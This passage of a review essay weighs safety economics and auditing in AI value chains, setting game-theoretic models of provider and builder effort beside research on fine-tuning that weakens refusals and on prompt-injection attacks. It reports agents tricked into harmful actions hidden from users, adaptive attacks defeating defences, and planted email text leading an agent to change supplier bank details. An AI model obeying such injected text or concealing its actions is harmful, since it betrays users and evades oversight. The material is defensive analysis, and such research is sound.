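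| Subsidy covers 36% of the builders' costs | 10.24 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 12.81 | 3.02 |

A minimum for the finished product either has no effect or raises safety. A minimum for the provider, which Tsoy calls upstream auditing, never lowers safety, but here it raises safety only after the provider has done all the work the builders would have done. Until then, it only moves work from the builders to the provider. That can still be worthwhile, because one provider does once what five builders would each have to do. With the provider's minimum at 49, the industry as a whole gains 4, although the provider loses 1.

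The subsidies show the same pattern. Paying half of the provider's costs moves all the work to the provider and leaves the total at 10. Subsidizing the builders raises the total, but it also makes their work cheaper, so the provider can't charge them as much for reducing that work and cuts its own effort from 25 to about 10. The government also has to fund the subsidies. Tsoy suggests recovering part of a provider subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit.

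Any rule that costs the firms money could drive them out of the market. With these numbers, the provider leaves if the product floor goes above about 16.5, or if fines raise accident costs by more than about 28 percent, when the total is only 11.3. Fines drive it out at a lower total because the builders keep paying them for the accidents that still happen. A minimum for the provider drives it out just above 100, when the total has barely changed. A provider with a more valuable model could stay in the market under much stricter rules, so only the order of these results matters, and even that could change with other numbers.

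A strict floor for the builders can also make the provider do more. With twelve builders and the other numbers unchanged, the provider earns more from each unit of work and chooses an effort of about 113, which counts as 10.6, and the builders add nothing. If the law requires 12, the provider raises its effort to 144 because the builders will pay it to spare them the extra work. In the full model, more rivals also reduce each builder's profit and lower its target, so more competition doesn't always mean more safety.

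"Audit" has a narrow meaning in these results. Tsoy assumes that a regulator can measure safety correctly, that fines are large enough to make every firm comply, and that the audit has a fixed cost and does not otherwise change what firms do. The model leaves out auditors who make mistakes or who want to please the firm that pays them. It also covers only errors that fall steadily with more training data, such as toxic replies, and excludes catastrophic risks. Like Laufer and colleagues' paper, it contains no data from real firms.

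### Why the two models disagree

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each unit of safety brings in the same revenue, but each unit the builder adds costs more than the last. The builder therefore adds the same amount however much the provider has contributed, and it makes up for a shortfall by the provider only when it has to meet a required minimum level of safety.

Tsoy reverses both assumptions. Each unit of the builder's own work costs the same, and each additional unit of total safety is worth less than the last, so the builder aims for a target level of total safety. The builder makes up the difference between the provider's contribution and that target with or without a floor, so a floor below the target gives the provider no new opportunity.

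Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other model's quadratic costs and to the fact that it does not directly model competition and bargaining. The costs do matter, but competition probably doesn't. Competition affects only A in the builder's rule, and therefore only the height of the target, and a floor below the target has no effect however high the target is. Laufer and colleagues do let the firms bargain, but over shares of revenue and before the provider invests. Tsoy's firms bargain after the provider has invested, over what the builder gains after paying for its own safety work.

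That difference in payment is enough to remove the backfiring even if the builder behaves exactly as Laufer and colleagues assume. In their worked example, all costs and the revenue rate equal 1. If the revenue share is replaced with a flat fee that splits the builder's gain equally after the provider has invested, then without a rule the provider brings the model to 0.25 and the builder adds 0.50, for a total of 0.75. With a floor of 0.74, if the provider did nothing, the builder would have to spend 0.5476 to reach the floor. That would leave a gain of 0.1924 to share, and the provider would get about 0.096, compared with the 0.1875 it earns by investing as before. When a floor makes the builder's work more expensive, the provider's help becomes more valuable, and under a negotiated fee the provider collects part of that value.

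The fee also matters in Tsoy's own model when the provider has already passed the builders' target. In the case with twelve builders, a floor of 10.5 would allow the provider to stop work and leave everything to the builders. Stopping would save the provider about 28 but lose it about 58 in fees, so it keeps working. With a fixed share of revenue, it might well have stopped.

A regulator who fears backfiring should therefore look at how builders pay their providers. Fees for access are common, which favours Tsoy's version, but a small builder that pays a published price per token does not negotiate its fee. A negotiated fee can reward safety only if the builder can tell how safe the model is when it agrees to pay. Otherwise, the provider has much the same reason to cut its safety work as under a fixed share. A credible audit would help, although neither paper models one.

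Tsoy argues in an appendix that competition among providers would lower their fees but leave the amount of safety work unchanged, because a builder with a better alternative can demand a lower price while the value of each extra unit of safety stays the same. The argument holds only if something hinders builders from switching providers, such as software they wrote for one model. Otherwise, the providers would compete their profits away. Lower fees would also bring a provider closer to leaving the market, so strict rules may be riskier when providers compete.

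### Total effort and the weakest link

Both models assume that the builder's work can replace the provider's, but Varian works out what happens when it can't. In his model, each party gains a fixed value if the system works and pays a fixed cost per unit of effort. The three kinds of city wall mentioned earlier are his cases of total effort, the weakest link and the best shot.

Suppose a failure costs the provider 20 and the builder 100, and a unit of effort costs the provider 4 and the builder 8. The chance of failure is 60 percent with no effort, and successive units of effort lower it to 35, 20, 11, 6 and 3 percent.

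If the chance of failure depends on the firms' total effort, the builder does three units and the provider none. The builder's third unit lowers the chance of failure by 9 points and saves the builder 9, which is more than the unit costs. The provider would gain only 1 from adding a fourth. In general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another party could do it at lower cost. The two firms together would do best if the provider did four units, which would cost 16 instead of 24 and make the product safer. Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent, since there too one party should do all the work.

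In the weakest-link case, getting from 60 to 35 percent takes one unit from each firm, getting to 20 takes another from each, and so on. The provider will do one unit but not a second, which would save it 3 and cost 4. The builder would do three, but it gains nothing by doing more than the provider, so both stop at one. The best division is now two units each. A regulator could achieve this by requiring two units from the provider alone, because the builder would match them. Requiring two from the builder alone would waste a unit, because the provider would still do only one.

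Varian finds that when parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, because the chance that one of them can do the work cheaply rises. If reliability depends on the weakest link, adding parties makes the system less reliable, because the chance that one of them finds the work expensive also rises. A long value chain could therefore reduce the risk from one weakness and increase the risk from another.

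The order of moves matters too, and in an AI value chain the provider goes first. Suppose again that reliability depends on total effort, but the provider now loses 100 from a failure and pays 8 per unit of effort, while the builder loses 30 and pays 4. If they chose at the same time, the provider would do three units and the builder none. If the provider goes first, it can free ride even without a safety rule, by doing nothing and relying on the builder to do two units. The provider's expected cost falls from 35 to 20, and the chance of failure rises from 11 to 20 percent. Varian concludes that reliability under total effort is highest when the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost moves first. Here that is the builder, but it can't finish its product before the model exists. Tsoy's provider also goes first, but it loses fees if it leaves the work to others, whereas the parties in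 Varian's model do not pay each other. Under the weakest link, going first gives no such advantage, because the second party at most matches the first.

### Liability when two parties can reduce a risk

If the provider and the builder can bargain freely, it may not matter which of them the law holds liable. Tsoy shows this for per-token fees, assuming the two also negotiate how much safety work the builder does. Suppose each builder has accident costs of 10 and the law moves 4 of them to the provider. The provider raises the fee by 4, and everyone's safety work and profit stay the same. Increasing their total liability does change behaviour. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also shrinks the business that pays for that work.

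A patient can't negotiate with either firm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by a Harvard economist of law, starts from parties who are strangers or at least have no contract with each other, and there the choice of legal rule matters a great deal. His parties are an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a cyclist, and both can take care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident costs 100:

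| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The total cost is lowest when both the injurer and the victim take care. Without liability, the injurer has no reason to take care, so only the victim does, and the total is 14. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every accident, even after taking care. The injurer then takes care, but the victim stops because they will be fully compensated, and the total is 13. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only after failing to take the care that the court requires. The injurer spends 3 on care to avoid paying, so the victim bears any loss and spends 2 to reduce it, and the total falls to 11. Strict liability leads to the same result if careless victims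 lose their right to compensation.

The best division depends heavily on the last row. If the chance of an accident with both taking care were 9 percent instead of 6, the total would be 14, and it would be better for the injurer alone to take care. The costs of care would be the same, but the victim's care would reduce the risk by less when added to the injurer's.

The common proposal to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, works when only that party should act. In Shavell's example, either party can prevent a loss of 100 entirely, one for 10 and the other for 20, so only the first should act. He warns that the idea may mislead when both parties should do something. In the first example above, under Varian's total-effort case, making the provider pay the builder's 100 after a failure leads the provider to do four units and the builder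 none, which is the best outcome. In Varian's weakest-link case, the same rule would fail because the builder, fully compensated, would do nothing, and then nothing the provider did would help. A negligence rule that requires two units from each firm solves the problem, because a firm that fell short would have to pay the other's loss.

A court needs more information to apply the negligence rule, because it has to work out how much care each party should have taken. To set the standard for one party, it generally needs to know what the other could have done and at what cost, so it needs something like the whole table. It also has to see what the party actually did. In Shavell's example, a court can't check how often a driver looks in the mirror, so the required standard can't include it, and a driver who meets the standard in every visible way has no reason under the negligence rule to look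 more often. Much of a provider's training work is similarly hidden from outsiders. Strict liability gives the injurer a reason to take even hidden care, because the injurer pays regardless of what the court can see, but it doesn't give the victim a reason to take hidden care. An audit that records what a firm did before any accident would let a court include more in the standard.

In *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, Shavell (1982) finds that liability rules lead both parties to behave well if they lead the second to act optimally when, and only when, the first has done so. He also finds that this may fail in an extension of his model. The builder's floor in Laufer and colleagues' model does not meet this condition, because it binds the builder whether or not the provider has done its part.

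## Experiments on which firm can remove a weakness

Laufer et al. and Tsoy both assume that a builder can make up for safety work the provider left undone. In their game, Laufer et al. also assume that the finished product is at least as safe as the model inside it. Experiments can test both assumptions by changing one firm's part of the product and keeping the other's the same.

### Fine-tuning and the provider's safeguards

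A builder that fine-tunes a model changes the weights that the provider's safety training produced. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts early research in which Llama 2 and Mixtral models that had refused every unsafe request refused only about 1 percent after researchers trained them on deliberately harmful examples. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals. OpenAI screens the data that customers use to fine-tune GPT-4o, but screening out harmful examples does not prevent this second effect.

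In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) later measured how often fine-tuning on ordinary data makes a model help with more harmful requests. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets, and sent each version 288 harmful requests. The share of requests answered with real help rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

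The type of training data made a large difference. In the main experiment, which used seven of the models, three of the datasets taught general instruction-following or coding, and 54 of the 63 versions trained on them crossed the 10-point line. The other two datasets each taught a narrow task, either school mathematics or medical questions. Only 3 of the 42 versions trained on these two crossed the line, and all 3 were copies of one model trained on mathematics.

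Other medical results are worse for a builder that trains its notes software on clinical examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on the same medical dataset substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that Cao and colleagues also used. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in longer conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made one family of models safer and three others less safe. Differences in training methods and test questions may explain why these studies disagree, but a builder can't predict the effect from the subject of its data.

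The share of harmful requests a model will answer can't be predicted from the training method either. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Between runs with the same model and data, the share of harmful requests answered differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. An auditor who approves a builder's data and method therefore still has to test the version the builder will sell.

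The firm that runs the training is in the best position to prevent the damage. With open weights, the builder runs it, and the provider may never see the result. If the provider hosts the fine-tuning, it controls the method while the builder chooses the data. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that protects the internal patterns behind refusal. In three subject areas, this method preserved refusals much better than standard training but slightly reduced performance on the task.

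Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others. The weakened versions still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but they refused less often. A monitor could perhaps use that information, although a builder that rents a hosted model has no access to its internal state.

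The researchers sent requests straight to the model, without a builder's filters or login page, so these experiments leave out most of the product. None of the models that Cao and colleagues tested had more than 32 billion parameters. Refusing to explain how to rob a bank also matters more in a public chatbot than in software that only doctors use, and testing for such refusals does not measure whether a medical note is accurate. But the results contradict the assumption that a product is at least as safe as the model it is built on, because a builder can lower safety without intending to.

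### The same application with different models

Prompt injection allows a more direct comparison of the two firms, because researchers can put different models in the same application. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 13 models and 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) read material that an attacker partly controlled. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. To succeed in most scenarios, they had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user.

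Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could choose their targets, so the researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. These worked 2.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL. A model's score on a hard science test explained little of the variation. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of it to the model's family and training, which only the provider controls.

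Providers can evidently make their models more resistant to attack. In the rerun, 16 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this gap overstates the improvement because some attacks were included for having worked on the older model. A builder can't retrain a hosted model, but it can switch to a safer one if it can find out which models are safer.

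The absolute rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against real products. Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers usually know less, but an agent that reads thousands of documents a day gives them many chances. Several of the companies whose models were tested also sponsored the competition and helped design the scenarios, though participants did not see the models' real names.

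*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models in one simple command-line agent and found an even wider spread in attack success, from 3.2 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Sonnet figure is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. The next lowest rate was 8.4 percent, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

The model also only partly explains whether an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models in two commercial coding agents, only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, since many attacks that succeeded in the competition also failed on a second try against the same model. Even so, a provider's published score for its model may be a poor guide to the security of a builder's product, which runs the model in different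 software.

### The same model with different defences

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested five models, each with no defence and with each of seven defences that a builder could add. They used 90 simulated office, software and marketplace cases, with 1,433 attacks for each combination of model and defence. The attacks tried to corrupt a decision within the agent's existing task, such as the size of a refund, rather than give it a new task. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no defence and with four of the seven defences, and the average percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked.

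| Builder's defence | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 17.4 | 20.6 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 95.3 |
| Repeat the user's request | 16.6 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 98.5 |
| Remove suspicious text | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 98.0 |
| Restrict tools and their inputs | 24.8 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 74.9 |
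| Track where each value came from | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

Here the builder's work can largely replace the provider's. The weakest model with suspicious text removed did better than the strongest model with no defence. The defence also helped less on a better model, lowering the attack success rate by 15.4 points on DeepSeek V3.1 and by 5.9 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That fits Tsoy's diminishing returns to safety better than Laufer's constant returns.

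The replacement is incomplete, however. No defence that let the agents do most of their work brought the average below 6.6 percent, and the one that almost eliminated attacks let them complete only about one task in eight. The two firms' contributions also overlap, because the defence that removes suspicious text uses the same model to find it. That defence caught most of the planted text that openly told the agent what to do, but much less of the text that misstated a fact. A false statement in a referral letter would look much like the rest of the letter. The builder can help by specifying which record settles a question, as Zhang and colleagues did in every case, but the model still has to follow that rule.

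Nguyen and colleagues also found large differences between defences. On a set of especially successful attacks, adding explicit warnings to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58 to 14 percent, while two ready-made filter models left it at about 44 percent. The warnings' effect on task completion depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate rose by 42 percentage points, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 17. A builder would therefore need to retest the defence whenever the provider changed the model.

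Most such tests use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep trying. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated campaigns of 500 rounds in which the attacker messaged the model directly and adapted to its replies. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, although the strongest held for about 250 rounds. A filter on the application's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The builder can run such a filter without the provider's help, but a filter can block a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a wrong diagnosis.

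Training, added filters and the builder's own rules may also fail on different inputs. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general models, medical models and separate filters on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and found distinct kinds of failure in each. A builder that buys a good filter may therefore still lack protection that the provider's training would have given it.

### Permissions that hold when the model is fooled

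A builder can also accept that someone will fool the model and limit what it can then do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task doesn't need. The alternative is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each program only the access its job requires.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured how much it helps to restrict an agent's tools. The experiment ran an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its security. The model was GPT-4o mini throughout, and it always saw the full list of tools. In one version the kernel let it use all of them, and in the other only those the task needed. Across 249 attack cases, each run three times, the restriction cut the attacks' success rate from 48 to 7 percent. The attacks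 still fooled the model, which tried 2,095 times to use a tool it had no permission for, but the kernel blocked every attempt.

Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that did whatever the attacker wanted. The permissions still stopped 181 of 248 attacks (73 percent). Because the attacker had full control of the agent, this protection came entirely from the builder.

The attacks that got through used only tools that the task needed. An agent that has to pay a bill needs permission to make payments, and that permission does not restrict who receives the money. Restricting tools did little in the Amazon study for the same reason, since the attacks there generally misused a tool that the agent needed. For the notes software, least privilege could stop a hijacked model from sending a referral, but not from writing a false sentence in the note it is supposed to write.

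The 7 percent figure is close to a best case. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's solution to each task. A builder has to set them before it knows what a doctor will ask for, and would probably allow more. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68 to 58 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss. The prototype also ran in a configuration that the kernel's proofs do not cover.

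### Faults between components that passed their own tests

So far, each weakness has belonged to one part of the product, but some faults appear only when two parts work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen even in a very simple system. Suppose a harmful action requires two abilities, and each of two agents has only one of them. A test of either agent alone would find no way to perform the action, but together they can perform it. Separate tests therefore cannot guarantee that the combined system is safe, though the proof does not show how often the problem occurs.

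Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for examples in working agents. They kept the model fixed and updated the software around it (stored memory, instructions and skills, and tools), with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both, and kept only the pairs in which each update was safe alone and did not interfere with the task. In one example, a prompt update adds a person to an authorised group, and a memory update stores a bank account that the group may use. That person gains access to the account only when both updates are present.

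On three benchmarks, combining two updates caused a safety failure in 22 of 157 pairs, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that failed even though each update alone and every pair in the set had passed. The researchers were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in real products, and these rates depend heavily on how they built the test cases.

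Alhindi simulated an accounts department in which five agents shared the work of paying suppliers. Each agent satisfied a common safety rule that no agent should combine exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and the power to change something. The team broke the rule because the agent that read emails could pass text to agents that had the other two. In 40 runs with a malicious email, the planted text reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and 7 times that agent changed a supplier's bank details. Replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice fields reduced both numbers to zero. The experiment covered only one team and one email, but it isolated the effect of the replacement because everything else stayed the same.

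In both experiments, changing one component could remove the fault, but knowing which change to make required seeing how the components fitted together. A single research team could see and control all of them. In a value chain, the memory might belong to the builder, a tool to a supplier and the model to the provider. Each firm might be able to fix the fault but unable to find it without information from the others.

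### The argument for auditing whole systems

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors should examine these interactions. A model audit usually takes place away from the product, and an application audit may show that something went wrong without showing why. In their example, a workplace mental health chatbot escalates a case even though each component may have done its job reasonably well. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds messages about late nights and deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report.

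Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual and they offer no measurements, but the experiments on combined updates support it. The experiments also show why such audits are expensive. Three components with ten versions each give 1,300 combinations of two or three components to check, and a new version of one component adds 120 more. Repeating a whole-system test after each update costs less than checking every combination, but it covers only the combinations that arise during the test. In the study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a method of this kind missed 12 of the 43 failures that pairs of updates had caused.

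An audit of permissions can be more thorough and take less work. Alhindi found the accounts team's weakness by tracing which agents could pass text to which others, before running any of them. This method requires a complete and unchanging list of what every component can access, including components that other firms supply. If agents choose new tools or partners while they work, the list goes out of date, and someone has to monitor the product in use. The monitor that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built let through only 3 of the 43 failures and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task.

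## Field studies of auditors paid by the firms they audit

An audit of the whole product is of little use if the auditor omits its findings. The best evidence on how often auditors do this comes from other industries, especially a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, strict safeguards barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other factories.

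*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the factories, the auditors and the regulator all thought the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

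Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits, and randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
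- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories above the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

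The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors still put 39 percent of factories just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 percent in repeat measurements. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

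About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 percent in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of it was in water pollution, and the dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings at factories under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

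The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it found less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report. The audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

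The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the other parts would have done much alone. Factories could still have looked for lenient auditors if repeat readings had been introduced without random assignment. Auditors who received higher fees could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory if nobody had repeated their readings.

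By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly to people who were not party to the audit. The old system looked cheap because its price did not include the harm to those people.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and, according to J-PAL, the factory pays a fixed cost. A firm can therefore bear the cost of its audit without choosing its auditor, although the experiment did not test random assignment with factories paying. India's 2025 national rules are less clear. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that firms may also hire auditors themselves and that the rules leave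 fees to later guidelines.

### Factory inspections and bond ratings

Large brands commission audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 violations instead of 6.5. They also reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

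The study compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. But nobody chose the payer at random or went back to recount the violations, so some factories may have been in better condition when they paid. Short and colleagues learned from interviews that the brands' decisions about who should pay did not depend on a factory's record, which makes that explanation less likely.

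The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. This may be because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had little chance to choose a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But the two studies measure different things, and neither separates the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying.

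Two credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, used to charge investors for bond ratings, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher before Standard & Poor's switched, and the gap disappeared afterwards. Standard & Poor's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

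A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, and interprets the higher ratings as more informative. It's hard to tell whether an auditor is lenient or well informed without a second reading to compare with the first, which the researchers in the Gujarat study had.

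Changing who pays can also introduce a new bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) finds that ratings paid for by investors are likely to lean towards what those investors prefer. An application builder that has spent a year adapting a model might likewise prefer a report that clears it, so having builders pay for audits of providers would not remove the conflict of interest.

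### How the conflict works

A firm that buys an audit usually wants to pass it, while the people who rely on the report want to know what is wrong. Under the old Gujarat system, the audited firm chose its own auditor.

An auditor that reports a serious fault risks losing next year's contract, and often other work too. Audit firms in Gujarat also sold environmental consulting, and the factories that used it spent more on it, on average, than on their audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest for AI auditors to sell consulting as well. Competition can make this worse, because a firm that can choose its auditor freely needs to find only one lenient auditor, however honest the others are.

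A firm that can decide what the audit covers may not need a lenient auditor. Gujarat's rules fixed the contents of the report, so an auditor who wanted to please a factory had to make up numbers. A builder of medical software can instead get a clean, truthful report by limiting the audit to information security.

Penalties do little to counter these pressures if nobody looks for errors. A Gujarat auditor could lose its certification for reporting false readings, but under the old system nobody routinely took a second reading to check the first.

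Auditors can favor the firms that pay them without being bribed. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the former US environmental official Cynthia Giles studied auditors of carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions that a project claims to have prevented. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) quotes them as blaming "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" towards the client. They looked at 95 projects from the registry Verra that were already known to have overstated their benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64 percent of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of these projects.

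Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the researchers picked these projects from the 2,485 on the registry because they were faulty. That is a fair objection to treating the 64 percent as an error rate, since an auditor that approves many projects could easily approve one bad one. The figure does suggest that the problem went beyond a few rogue auditors, but it can't show that payment was the cause, because there was no comparison group of auditors chosen and paid by someone other than the firms they audited.

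### Can reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Auditors have a reason to resist pressure from their clients, because a report from an auditor known to be lax is worth little. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, concludes that reputation can keep credit ratings sound whether investors or issuers pay. It blames distorted ratings more on regulators' reliance on them than on who pays. Compulsory AI audits could have the same problem, because a firm that needs a certificate only to satisfy a rule may not care whether anyone believes it.

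The Gujarat data allow a rough test of the argument. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had hired themselves. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations, and the best showed no clear bias.

Compared with audit firms at the 25th percentile of accuracy, those at the 75th charged 12 percent higher fees, and their clients received 22 percent fewer costly penalties. With so few firms, the fee difference could be due to chance. The head of the regulator said the agency could tell good auditors from bad ones. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that clean factories paid extra for a report the regulator would believe, while dirty factories bought cheap ones.

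If that is right, reputation kept some honest auditors in business but did not make the others honest. It had the least effect at the dirty factories, where accurate reports mattered most. It worked only because the regulator could tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, which a hospital buying AI software may not be able to do.

Liability could help by making an auditor pay for the harm that a bad report allows. None of these studies varied what an auditor owed after an error, so they can't show how well this works. But the threat of decertification failed in Gujarat because errors were rarely discovered, and lawsuits have a similar problem. A patient harmed by a false note would have to trace the harm to the software, find the flaw that caused it, and show that a competent auditor would have caught that flaw. Liability is probably more useful against an auditor that claims to have run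 tests it never ran, since records could prove that.

### What carries over to AI

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that in most third-party audits of algorithms, as in the old Gujarat audits, the audited firm pays a separate organisation to audit it. In the paper's highest grade of independence, a party other than the audited firm appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access.

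Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits of leading AI companies: auditors' pay should not depend on the results, auditors should face limits on selling other services, and staff should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. These rules would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. But an auditor on a flat fee can still lose the next contract, so the rules don't replace having someone independent choose the auditor.

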